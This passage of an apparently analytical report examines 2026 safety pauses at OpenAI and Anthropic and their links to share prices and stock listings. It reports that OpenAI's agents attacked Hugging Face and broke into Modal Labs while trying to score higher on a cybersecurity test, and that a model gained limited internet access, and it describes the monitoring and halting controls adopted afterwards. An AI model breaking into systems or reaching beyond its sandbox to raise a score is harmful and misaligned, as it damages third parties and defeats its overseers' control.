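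Named investors hardly discussed the delay in public. 정 reports bargain hunting after the previous week's fall and a view in the market that stronger safety measures had raised trust in the company, but attributes neither to anyone. By 2 December the shares had gained 34% in a week. In *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, Moadel (2026) looked ahead to insider sales and the end of the lock-up, the period in which existing shareholders have agreed not to sell. Those could move the price a lot without any news about safety.

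Sunil (2026), in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*, reported that AI shares had fallen in September after Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The two reactions are compatible, because an industry-wide slowdown could reduce demand for chips and data centres everywhere, whereas Anthropic will still pay for its computing during its own six-week delay. If investors dislike slowing down, they may object most to a coordinated slowdown, which Amodei and many of his critics think is necessary. But Anthropic had no listed shares in September, so nobody can compare how the same stock responded to the call and to the delay.

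### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training because its models had acted in ways it did not intend. Its AI agents attacked Hugging Face over the summer and also broke into another company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported on 30 July that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced the pause.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for the models it planned to release next. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, so it may be the pause Altman had mentioned. OpenAI said the pause was not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. The company had also concluded that another model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, a level at which it had promised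 to pause development.

OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs and tests during the pause, but SmarterX reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. It said it would not pass the cost directly to customers, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that the cost will reduce profit margins instead.

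OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described what the company had changed. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a model's output within seconds. Staff must present a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before release.

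OpenAI paused in August, when a 2026 listing was still possible, as Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told staff the day after the announcement. It paused again in September, after Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing. If a planned listing had discouraged OpenAI from pausing, it would probably have avoided doing so in August and been more willing in September. The two pauses are therefore slight evidence against that idea, but they are only two events, and in both the company was dealing with an alarming model and would have looked reckless if it had carried on.

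OpenAI's rewriting of the Preparedness Framework is harder to judge. The company announced it with the August pause, explaining that most of the document dated from 2023, when the dangers were still theoretical. That explanation is reasonable, but a company that has just experienced the consequences of its promise to stop also has a motive to soften it, whether or not it plans to sell shares. A new version that still required OpenAI to stop at the Critical level would fit the company's explanation better than one that left the decision to judgement. The safety cases could support either interpretation, since they put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed but let reviewers decide how much proof is enough.

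### Why OpenAI is not listing in 2026

On 11 September, Sam Altman told Fortune that, "given everything happening with safety", it would be an ill-advised moment for OpenAI to go public. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) calls this the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list in 2026. Altman was speaking days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had set off public alarm. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that he said he was happy to be able to do the necessary safety work "as a private company".

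Other explanations had been in the press since June:

| Explanation | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Altman's own account, and a training pause a few weeks earlier | OpenAI was already weighing 2027 in June, before September's alarm |
| Valuation | Reports that Altman had turned down an earlier listing at a lower price and wanted $1 trillion | The reports relied on unnamed sources |
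| Market conditions | AI shares were nervous, and fell on the Monday after the interview | Anthropic sold its shares above the proposed price range two months later |
| Private money | Investors put in $122 billion in March, and OpenAI was raising about $30 billion more by November | It explains why OpenAI could wait, but not why it wanted to |

The June reports hurt some of OpenAI's backers. Shares in SoftBank, which expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell by as much as 13%, according to Dina. So OpenAI was under some pressure to list sooner, and its resistance fits all four explanations about equally well.

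Garfinkle, who reported Altman's remarks for Fortune, accepted that the safety fears were real but wondered whether it was easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns. OpenAI's weaker finances would be an obvious example, but they became public only later. Three days before the interview, Friar had told a conference that annualised revenue grew by 20% between June and July. OpenAI's leaders may have foreseen a slowdown that outsiders didn't, but nothing published so far shows that they did.

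The explanations also overlap, because public alarm about AI lowers the price investors will pay, and a company under investigation for its agents' behaviour would have to describe both the behaviour and the investigation in its prospectus. Altman told Fortune that the timing depended partly on how society felt about the technology. He could have meant responsibility or price, and because plenty of private money was available, he didn't have to decide which mattered more.

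If safety was OpenAI's main reason for waiting, it should be willing to turn down a listing at $1 trillion while the safety work is unfinished, whereas if price was the main reason, it should list soon after someone offers that much. Neither has happened yet. Altman named no test, safeguard or law that OpenAI was waiting for, so even a listing in 2027 might not show which reason was the main one. His remark about staying private implies that he expects safety work to be harder at a listed company. Amodei, by contrast, said at the Nasdaq that the money from listing had strengthened Anthropic's resolve, though each man was defending his own company's choice.
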